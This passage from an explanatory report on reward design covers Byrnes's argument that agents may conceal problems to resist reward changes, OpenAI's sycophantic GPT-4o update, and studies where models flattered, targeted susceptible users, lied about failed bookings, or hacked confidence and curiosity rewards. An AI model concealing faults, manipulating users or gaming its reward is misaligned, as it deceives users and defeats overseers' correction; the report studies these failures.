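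Byrnes imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable coefficients, one for each measurement. If every setting would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something dangerous, a sophisticated way of choosing among the settings doesn't help. The false steps in the fitness example are a mild version of this problem. The argument depends on the claim that every setting is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples rather than a proof. The argument is more convincing for an agent that can outwit its users than for a limited one, which may be unable to reach the harmful options.

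Silver and Sutton could reply that the user would notice the harm and correct it. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix today's agents by noticing bad behaviour and editing the reward, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the edit and plan around it.

An agent that plans to maximise its current reward function might resist a change to that function. Suppose its behaviour earns 10 a day for 100 days, but on the sixth day the user will notice a problem and change the reward function unless the agent hides the problem. After the change, the agent's new behaviour would be worth only 2 a day by the old measure. If the agent accepts the change, it expects 5 × 10 + 95 × 2 = 240 by that measure. If it hides the problem, and doing so lowers its reward by 1 a day for all 100 days, it expects 100 × 9 = 900. An agent that can't plan ahead wouldn't make this comparison.

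Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, argues that an agent would not learn to accept changes to its reward function just because it had been through many of them. The agent still has some desires now, and if those desires concern the future, a change that would stop the agent from pursuing them counts as a loss.

The objection changes if the agent aims at the upper level instead. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that the user's feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, and the measurements as a means to it. Such an agent would have no reason to protect an outdated reward function, because a better one would bring better feedback. But it could also improve the feedback by misleading or pressuring the user. A designer would therefore have to protect either the process of correction or the user's judgement,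 depending on which level the agent aims at. Silver and Sutton don't say how to do either.

One reader who disagreed with Byrnes's post thought developers could build sophisticated AI systems that don't act as ruthless maximisers, and said they already seem to be doing so. Byrnes replied that today's language models get their abilities mainly by imitating people, which he thinks can't take them far beyond existing human knowledge. He pointed out that nobody knows how to build a superhuman Go player without methods that produce a maximiser. The disagreement is partly about which kind of AI will be most capable. Byrnes still held his view in July 2026, when he published a post called "RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI".

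### Approval as part of the reward function

Silver and Sutton's comparison with human goal-setting raises the question of why people let others correct their goals. Byrnes answers that the human brain has its own reward function, which includes approval from others. His earlier post *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a part that learns during a person's lifetime and a part that genes largely determine. The second part, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes believes that some of these drives are social. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he splits the social drives into four streams: sympathy, approval, schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune) and provocation.

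Approval reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. You feel good if a friend seems pleased with what you are doing, and bad if the friend seems unhappy. According to Byrnes, the reward then spreads to situations where you only imagine what the friend would think. He uses this to explain pride and why people follow social norms when nobody is watching.

Byrnes also uses approval reward to explain long-term plans. He thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually feels good about saving straight away, because they tell their friends about the plan or imagine doing so. This gives them an immediate reward for what seems to be accepting discomfort now for a benefit later.

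Most reward functions that engineers give to agents depend on what the agent does or what happens around it. Byrnes's approval reward also depends on what a person is thinking, including what they want. People can therefore feel good or bad about their own desires, and they can come to want different things if the people they admire would approve. An agent without such a reward judges a change of goals only by whether the change would help it achieve the goals it already has.

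He thinks rewarding an agent for good behaviour would not have the same effect. He imagines an engineer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He argues that the robot would develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them. If the robot could see the button, it would want someone to press it and might eventually seize it. A company that rewards its chat model for users' ratings is also rewarding outward behaviour.

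Byrnes expects language models to show some signs of approval reward because they learn from human writing, though he takes no side on whether these would last in more powerful models. Agents that learn mainly by reinforcement would have no approval reward unless programmers built it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

The cell groups that Byrnes thinks produce these rewards are hypothetical, and his everyday examples have other possible explanations. He doesn't claim that approval reward would make a powerful agent safe. When a reader suggested that such an agent might modify itself or find clever ways to fool people into approving, he replied that he had similar strong concerns but no proof that the idea would fail.

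Another reader reported switching from imagining the approval of a generally good person to imagining that of a fictional character they chose. They then felt proud of selfish actions that had never made them proud before. A single anecdote is weak evidence, but it suggests a possible flaw, which is that an agent rewarded by an imagined judge could replace that judge with one who approves of what it does.

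### Testing the dispute in the grid

As in Byrnes's account, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner continues to receive a kind of social reward when it is alone. They also assume from the start that the learner is socially motivated, which is close to giving it an innate reward for approval. But their reward model depends only on the state and the action, so it can't reward the learner for having particular desires.

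The two accounts of human behaviour predict different responses when an admired person's values change. Someone who had copied the person's old rewards would keep acting on them until new feedback altered the copy, while someone who wanted the person's approval could change their behaviour as soon as they learned of the change.

The experiment gives some support to Silver and Sutton's idea that a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of autonomous learning, because a learned reward guided 6,000 episodes of further learning in harder grids. However, the learner had already spent 6,000 episodes with the caregiver, so the amount of human data was not small by comparison. When the reward model had much less data, the learner hacked it, which supports Byrnes's point that a learned reward can be exploited. The experiment doesn't test whether a user could correct the reward in time,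 because the caregiver never returned.

The formula for U also gives an undertrained learner a reason to avoid the caregiver. With the average overestimate of 0.05, 20 steps of circling earn a net 0.55 when the caregiver is absent. When the caregiver is present, the same steps earn nothing from the reward model and lose 0.45 in movement penalties. In the experiments, the learner couldn't control whether the caregiver was there. If it could close a door between them, it would earn more by closing the door and circling. It could discover this without any concept of deception. If the reward model copied the caregiver perfectly, closing the door wouldn't change what the learner earned.

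Two additions to the grid would test the dispute more directly. Researchers could bring the caregiver back in perhaps 1 episode in 50 and keep training the reward model on its responses. If the loops disappeared after a few visits, Silver and Sutton's claim about correction would hold, at least in this small world. Researchers could then add the door and a button that triggers the caregiver's reward without a visit to the green square. If the corrected learners began to close the door or press the button, that would support Byrnes's view that correction works only while the agent has no way around it.

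## User approval added to ChatGPT's training rewards

Silver and Sutton want users' feedback to determine how an agent's other rewards are weighted. In April 2025, OpenAI used such feedback more directly, as an additional reward. It trained an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

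### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI gave two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It is longer and explains how OpenAI trains its chat models. The models first learn from example answers written by people or by other models. OpenAI then trains them with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate their answers.

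The reward signals used to train ChatGPT cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. OpenAI tests many such changes separately and then combines them in one model.

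OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. This is much like the misalignment by composition that Klissarov and colleagues described in NetHack. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably added to the sycophancy.

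The two accounts don't quite match. The earlier one describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models and blames too much focus on short-term feedback, while the later one says the reward signal was added. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old model back before paying users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

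### How a larger weight favours flattery

An invented example shows how user ratings could have this effect. A user asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. One answer explains the risks, and the other calls the plan brilliant. The main reward gives the accurate answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5. A model that predicts users' ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If w is the weight on the ratings, the totals are

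accurate: 0.9 + 0.3w  flattering: 0.5 + 0.8w

The flattering answer ranks higher once w exceeds 0.8, but training with a KL penalty doesn't make the model always give the higher-ranked answer. The table uses the formula from the drawer-opening experiments, with a penalty weight of 0.2 and a model that was equally likely to give either answer before this stage of training.

| Weight on user ratings | Accurate answer's total | Flattering answer's total | How often the model flatters |
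|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 73% |

When user ratings have a weight of 0.4, the accurate answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but the model flatters more than twice as often as it would without the ratings. A developer who checked only which answer scored higher would miss this increase.

The example can also show how three harmless-looking changes might add up. The accurate answer starts with a lead of 0.4. Suppose the user ratings reduce the lead by 0.2, and the changes to memory and data each reduce it by 0.15. Any one change leaves the accurate answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1.

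Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Under light training, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can be enough. The effect is small if the model already corrects the user almost every time, because there is little agreement to amplify.

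In the restaurant example, flattery still falls from 50% to 27% when the ratings have a weight of 0.4, so by this test they don't amplify it. They only undo part of the main reward's correction, which is close to OpenAI's description of a primary signal losing its influence.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, taking more samples increased agreement with the user on these prompts and reduced it on the others.

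Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the restaurant example with a weight of 1.2, that penalty is 0.2, which cancels the flattering answer's lead and returns the model to flattering half the time. The penalty needs software that can detect agreement reliably, and a model might learn to exploit the software's mistakes. They have not trained a model with the penalty.

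### Why the tests passed the model

OpenAI checked the new model with fixed sets of test prompts in areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch the model encouraging bad plans from users who meant no harm.

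OpenAI also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, good ratings partly confirmed that the training had worked as designed, but they could not show that the reward was training the model to behave badly.

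Expert testers, who talk to each model at length before release, had a better chance of noticing the problem. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers over these impressions, which Willison (2025) called the biggest miss. However, the testers' warning was vague, and its importance is easier to see in hindsight.

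### Experiments with published weights

OpenAI has not published the reward weights, and its explanation is its own early judgement. A proper test would involve training eight models, one for each combination of the three changes, and comparing how sycophantic they were. OpenAI has not released such results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

Meta has published a similar experiment, including the weights given to each reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a Llama 3 model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and "Love" reactions, which are hearts that Meta AI chatbot users can attach to answers. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights controlled how much each reward counted in training overall. They then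 tested the versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Version | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Love weight | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

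The weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7 throughout, but the helpfulness score dropped as the weight on Love rose. A new signal can therefore weaken an older one even if the older one's weight stays the same, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. Safety scores also fell. Han and colleagues say in their summary that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

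The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. Users tend to give a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to end conversations for no reason, and it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love reward only when an answer is also helpful enough, which is similar to EIPO's constraint.

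Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The study found that answers became more cheerful, but it didn't measure sycophancy. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### Models that treat susceptible users differently

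Average ratings can look good even if a model harms a small group. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used other language models to simulate the users because they expected the experiment to raise ethical problems with real people.

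In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. A minority of them gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged the urge. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and to give the others appropriate advice. It told the groups apart using descriptions of each user's character, which suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues found that the model could also learn the difference without this information.

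A model that harmed only susceptible users would behave properly in 98 of every 100 randomly chosen conversations. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. To find the harm, a developer would have to look specifically at how the model treated susceptible users.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say it had made the booking. When Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety examples improved scores on standard tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in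 the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data.

Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this training. The results show what can happen if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users, but not how common such users are in reality. The simulated users' ratings depended on instructions that the researchers wrote, and real users may not be as easy to recognise.

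### Memory and other causes of agreement

ChatGPT's memory could help a model recognise what a particular user wants to hear. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at Meta, found a broad effect in a controlled test. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a made-up user, and counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed correcting or questioning.

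Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the failure rate by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect came from information about the user. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The experiment used invented profiles and didn't reproduce OpenAI's memory changes, but its results make memory a plausible part of the April problem.

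Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three datasets of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest where the user was right. The finding weakens the idea that people generally teach models to flatter them, though a model could still learn from such data that agreement is good in itself.

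Ratings from ChatGPT's users may be more biased than these averages suggest. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person may share the mistake. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, the gap was 23.4 points for false claims about moral or personal matters. It was 3.4 points in a collection from paid workers and slightly negative in a third collection that sampled people from five countries. This pattern fits the conjecture, but the collections differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

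Rewards other than user approval can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, and some of the instructions rewarded agreement. The one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model using scores from a judge that followed these instructions, and trained other copies using instructions for the opposite values.

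After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under instructions that stressed the values and 36.9% under the opposite instructions, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 after 10 steps. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 random values had effects in both directions, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. They also cite a 2026 study in *Nature*, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

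### Sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI's main response in training was to add another reward. The company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests on real users, the faster model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

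If the same scorer supplied both the reward and these results, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the sycophancy that the scorer recognises. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* makes a related criticism. It says subtler sycophancy is a large improvement on the obnoxious kind, but warns that training against sycophancy could teach a model to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous in the long run.

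Sycophancy also remains hard to compare across studies. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), identified five ways of measuring it and found that researchers were not testing whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. OpenAI's figure of 0.145 therefore can't be compared with the percentages from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. In their 2026 tests without user profiles, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some developers' models had far less of the problem than others.

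OpenAI promised in May 2025 to include sycophancy tests in its release process, and by August it had begun to measure sycophancy and report the results in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October, extends this work to the effects on vulnerable users. It describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and new tests, including tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI says the work reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%.

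The company also said that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, are difficult to predict. They also found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. If people return to a chatbot that flatters them, rewarding the chatbot for their return won't make it more honest.

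OpenAI has promised to block a release based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Whether it has kept this promise is harder to check, because a published sycophancy score doesn't show what the company would do if testers again had concerns about a model with good test results.

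## Curiosity and self-confidence rewards in language-model training

Rewarding a chat model for user approval can lead it to flatter people. Many language models also learn from a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, software compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution and rewards a match. Flattery doesn't help here, but the reward tends to narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Once one method works, training makes it more likely and the alternatives less likely, including some that might have solved harder problems. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that training on accuracy alone can cause performance to level off or even fall.

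In 2025, several groups responded by bringing back the novelty bonus. Others stopped using known solutions and rewarded models for confidence, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding curiosity.

### A capped bonus for surprising answers

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting visits. They turned each solution into a list of numbers describing its content, sorted the lists into cells and counted how often the model's solutions fell into each one. This failed because most solutions fell into the same few cells, so almost nothing looked new. Plain counts also fail in Atari, but there it is because almost every screen looks new.

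The researchers then used the model's own surprise. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a solution of T tokens, the bonus is

B = −(1/T)·Σ log π(oₜ | question and earlier tokens)

where oₜ is the token the model chose at step t. If the model gave each chosen token a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11. If it gave each one 0.5, B is about 0.69. The total reward is

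r_total = r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B)

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of r, and ω is a mixing weight that usually falls during training.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω is 1 and the bonus is capped at 0.25. If a confident solution gets a bonus of 0.05 and a surprising one gets the full 0.25, a surprising right answer scores 1.25, a confident right answer 1.05, a surprising wrong answer −0.75 and a confident wrong answer −0.95. Every right answer still scores higher than every wrong one, and confident mistakes score lowest. An ordinary entropy bonus can't single out confident mistakes, because it is the same whichever token the model picks.

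Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from Alibaba with about 4 billion parameters, on a set of roughly 17,000 maths problems. The baseline was GRPO, a learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and judges each one against the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The baseline, trained with only the correctness reward, averaged 48.2% over four maths tests, and adding the bonus raised the average to 50.6%. The score on MATH, the easiest of the four, barely changed (87.3% to 87.7%). Scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions each rose by 2.5 points, which is less than one extra problem per attempt because an AIME year has 30 problems. Dai and colleagues give no error bars in their results table.

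The share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. This is a better measure of whether the model tries a wider range of solutions.

How the bonus faded made a large difference. A constant bonus gave an average of 48.2%, the same as no bonus. A steady decline gave 48.7%, and a curved (cosine) one gave 49.7%. The full gain appeared only when the researchers kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly. They think the gradual schedules weakened exploration too soon.

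GRPO's formula suggests another possible reason. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and their bonuses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their correctness rewards are equal, so only the bonuses distinguish them. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer with the 0.3 bonus an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single right answer would get among three wrong ones without any bonus. Cutting ω to a tenth shrinks the differences and the standard deviation equally, so the advantage stays at 1.73. If the software applies the formulas as written, neither the cap nor a gradual decline in ω does much to limit the bonus's effect on questions that the model always gets wrong, but setting ω to zero removes it.

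The bonus also kept the model's confidence more informative. Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. This gap gradually disappeared without the bonus but remained with it.

In a second version, Dai and colleagues used PPO and trained several estimators of future reward on different subsets of the data. The bonus was how much the estimators disagreed. Using 16 estimators raised the average score from 46.5% to 48.6%, while using two made almost no difference. The disagreement shrank during training, much as a count-based bonus does.

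### What counts as new in a piece of text

A new room in Montezuma's Revenge is easy to recognise, but novelty in text could refer to the tokens, the line of reasoning or the final answer. A model can game a reward for each kind of novelty in a different way.

A bonus for unlikely tokens can reward odd wording as much as a new idea. When a model samples its own text, the average bonus of −log π equals the model's entropy, so without a correctness reward the best policy would be to write at random. A model choosing evenly among 50,000 tokens would receive about 10.8 per token indefinitely, a text version of the noisy-TV problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards unlikely steps in a model's reasoning and adds a penalty so that a few extremely improbable tokens can't dominate the reward.

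*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) instead compares whole solutions, which is closer to what designers want from exploration. It reports that models whose solutions differ more also tend to reason better. Depending on how the difference is calculated, a model could still raise such a measure by reordering its steps or adding unnecessary ones.

Rewarding unusual final answers is riskier in maths, where a problem often has only one correct answer. If 10 of 16 attempts reach it, a bonus for rare answers goes to the six wrong attempts. Such a bonus can help when most attempts are wrong, or when a question has many good answers.

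### Confidence in place of correctness

A correctness reward limits the damage from a poor novelty bonus, but it requires someone to supply the correct answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues removed this requirement in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). Their method, Intuitor, uses GRPO but replaces the correctness reward with the model's confidence in what it writes. This reward is intrinsic by this report's definitions, and it is the only one the model gets apart from a small KL penalty.

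They measure confidence by self-certainty, which is the average over all tokens of

KL(U, p) = −(1/V)·Σ log(V·p_j)

Here V is the number of possible tokens, p_j is the probability of token j, and U gives every token the same probability. If a model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives each a probability of 0.25, its self-certainty is 0. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.43, and with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 2.08.

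The formula gives all words equal weight, so most of the score comes from words the model is unlikely to use. Changing the last set of probabilities to 0.97, 0.028, 0.001 and 0.001 raises self-certainty to 2.97, although the probability of the most likely word is no higher than before. The formula also doesn't measure whether the answer is right. It is used in the hope that confidence and correctness go together.

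Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, sampling seven solutions to each. The table shows the percentage of test questions the larger model answered correctly. The first two tests cover maths and the last two cover programming, which was not part of the training.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
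| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer in the group | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly worse than rewarding correct answers in maths and clearly better in programming. The smaller model's programming results were mixed. It scored higher with the self-certainty reward on LiveCodeBench (9.9% against 5.6%) but lower on CRUXEval-O (29.6% against 32.8%). Before training, that model often answered with repetitive nonsense and scored close to zero, so part of its improvement came from learning to write a usable answer.

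When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to measure confidence, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. The frozen copy assigned very high confidence to the extra text, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model measured its own confidence, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the confidence measure during training prevents such exploitation.

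After only 10 updates, the larger model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly higher than at the end of training. These differences are small enough to be chance, but later studies found much larger declines.

### Why the gains do not last

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five rewards based on confidence or agreement. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and tuned the settings for each reward separately. Under every reward, accuracy rose at first, sometimes as fast as when they rewarded correct answers, and eventually fell. The most stable settings they found for majority voting only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps.

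The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a solution produced very short answers, because each added token lowers the total. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting, which rewards the most common answer in the group, and self-certainty degraded most slowly.

He and colleagues explain the common pattern by showing that these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. Under majority voting with a KL penalty of weight β, if the most common answer has probability p, one full round of training would raise it to

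p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1, the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 40%, and the right answer has a probability of 35%. After three rounds, the wrong answer has a probability of 93% and the right one about 4%. Real training moves more slowly but in the same direction. If the most common answer had been right, the same process would have raised accuracy and looked like learning.

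He and colleagues checked this by training the model on 25 problems, one at a time. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. But training on problems where the model mostly reinforced wrong answers could still lead it to solve two other problems correctly. Test scores can therefore rise early in training even if the model corrects few of its mistakes on the training problems.

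Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran Intuitor on newer models in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. In one run with Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on held-out maths problems fell from 73.43% to zero. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also ended at zero accuracy. In another experiment, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%, so the size of the decline depends on the setup. These runs used the current model to measure confidence, so updating the measure as the model trains doesn't always prevent the decline.

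One of their examples shows that a model's confidence can fail to match its accuracy. The model had to list the divisors of 284. It worked out that 284/2 = 142 but left 142 off its list, then checked the list repeatedly without catching the mistake. The later version of the model was more confident than the earlier one.

Two other studies examined which models are at risk. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that confidence rewards improved base models, which are only trained to predict text, but tended to worsen models also trained to follow instructions, which it attributes to the latter's lower entropy. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that collapse is more likely with more training problems and higher initial entropy, and that initially confident models don't collapse. Both could be right, since a confident model may gain little from the reward and lose some accuracy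 without collapsing. But the Llama model that fell to zero had been trained to follow instructions, so such training doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

A developer could stop training before the decline, but predicting it would normally require testing the model on problems with known answers, which Intuitor was meant to make unnecessary. He and colleagues suggest limiting confidence rewards to small, specialised sets of problems, where they found no collapse.

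Lu and colleagues tried to fix the reward itself. Their method sorts the tokens in each solution by the model's certainty, from highest to lowest, and compares solutions at ten points along this ranking. One solution beats another if the model's certainty is higher at eight or more of them, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. A solution therefore can't earn a reward just by having a few extremely confident passages.

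On Qwen3-1.7B, the final model averaged 45.3% over 12 tests, against 43.5% for Intuitor at its best point during training and 39.2% for the original model. It also beat a model trained on correct answers, which averaged 43.8%. This is surprising and may mean the settings suited that baseline poorly. The new method slows the decline, but its reward still can't detect mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

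### A teacher that learns about its student

Rewarding a model's confidence is safer when something outside the model can confirm it. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined a reward for curiosity about the user with a reward for the whole conversation. A language model played a teacher who did not know whether the student preferred stories or hands-on activities. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, played the student.

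This design comes closest to mixing task, intrinsic and social rewards, although the formula contains only two numbers:

total reward = score for the conversation + 9·(curiosity reward at each turn)

A reward model trained on preferences between conversations scores the lesson at the end. This score is the task reward, because it measures how good the lesson was, and also a social signal, because it comes from another judge's preferences. The teacher gets no separate reward from the student's replies but can learn from them what the student likes.

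To calculate the curiosity reward, a separate model, Gemma 7B, estimates the probability of each learning style after each turn, based on the conversation so far. Most versions of the reward compare this estimate with the student's true style, which the researchers assigned. These versions are not strictly intrinsic, since they depend on information the teacher doesn't have.

If p is the estimated probability of the true style, an unshaped reward gives the teacher p − 0.5 at every turn, while a reward with potential-based shaping gives only the increase in p since the last turn. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on the first turn and stays there, the shaped reward adds up to 0.4 over ten turns and the unshaped one to 4. With the weight of 9, these become 3.6 and 36, so the unshaped reward gives the teacher a strong incentive to keep talking. In the experiment, the teacher trained with the unshaped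 reward learned to prolong its conversations, and fewer of them finished within the limit.

Wan and colleagues compared each version with a teacher trained on the conversation score alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged in which of two conversations the teacher adapted better to the student, and which conversation was better overall. The table shows how often each version won.

| Curiosity reward at each turn | Adapted better | Better conversation |
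|---|---|---|
| Increase in p (shaped) | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Increase in log p (shaped) | 74% | 57.5% |
| p − 0.5 (unshaped) | 63% | 40.5% |
| Certainty about either style (unshaped) | 48.25% | 64.75% |

Shaping prevented the teacher from padding its conversations, but the version that rewarded increases in p did no better on overall quality than the unshaped version. Only the logarithmic version beat the baseline on both measures.

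Wan and colleagues' claim that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged holds only if the final potential is fixed. Their shaped rewards add up to the final value of p minus its starting value, so a teacher can earn up to 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 by revealing the student's style, even if this does not improve the conversation score. This departure from true shaping probably helped, because the conversation score did not depend on the student's preference and so gave the teacher little reason to discover it.

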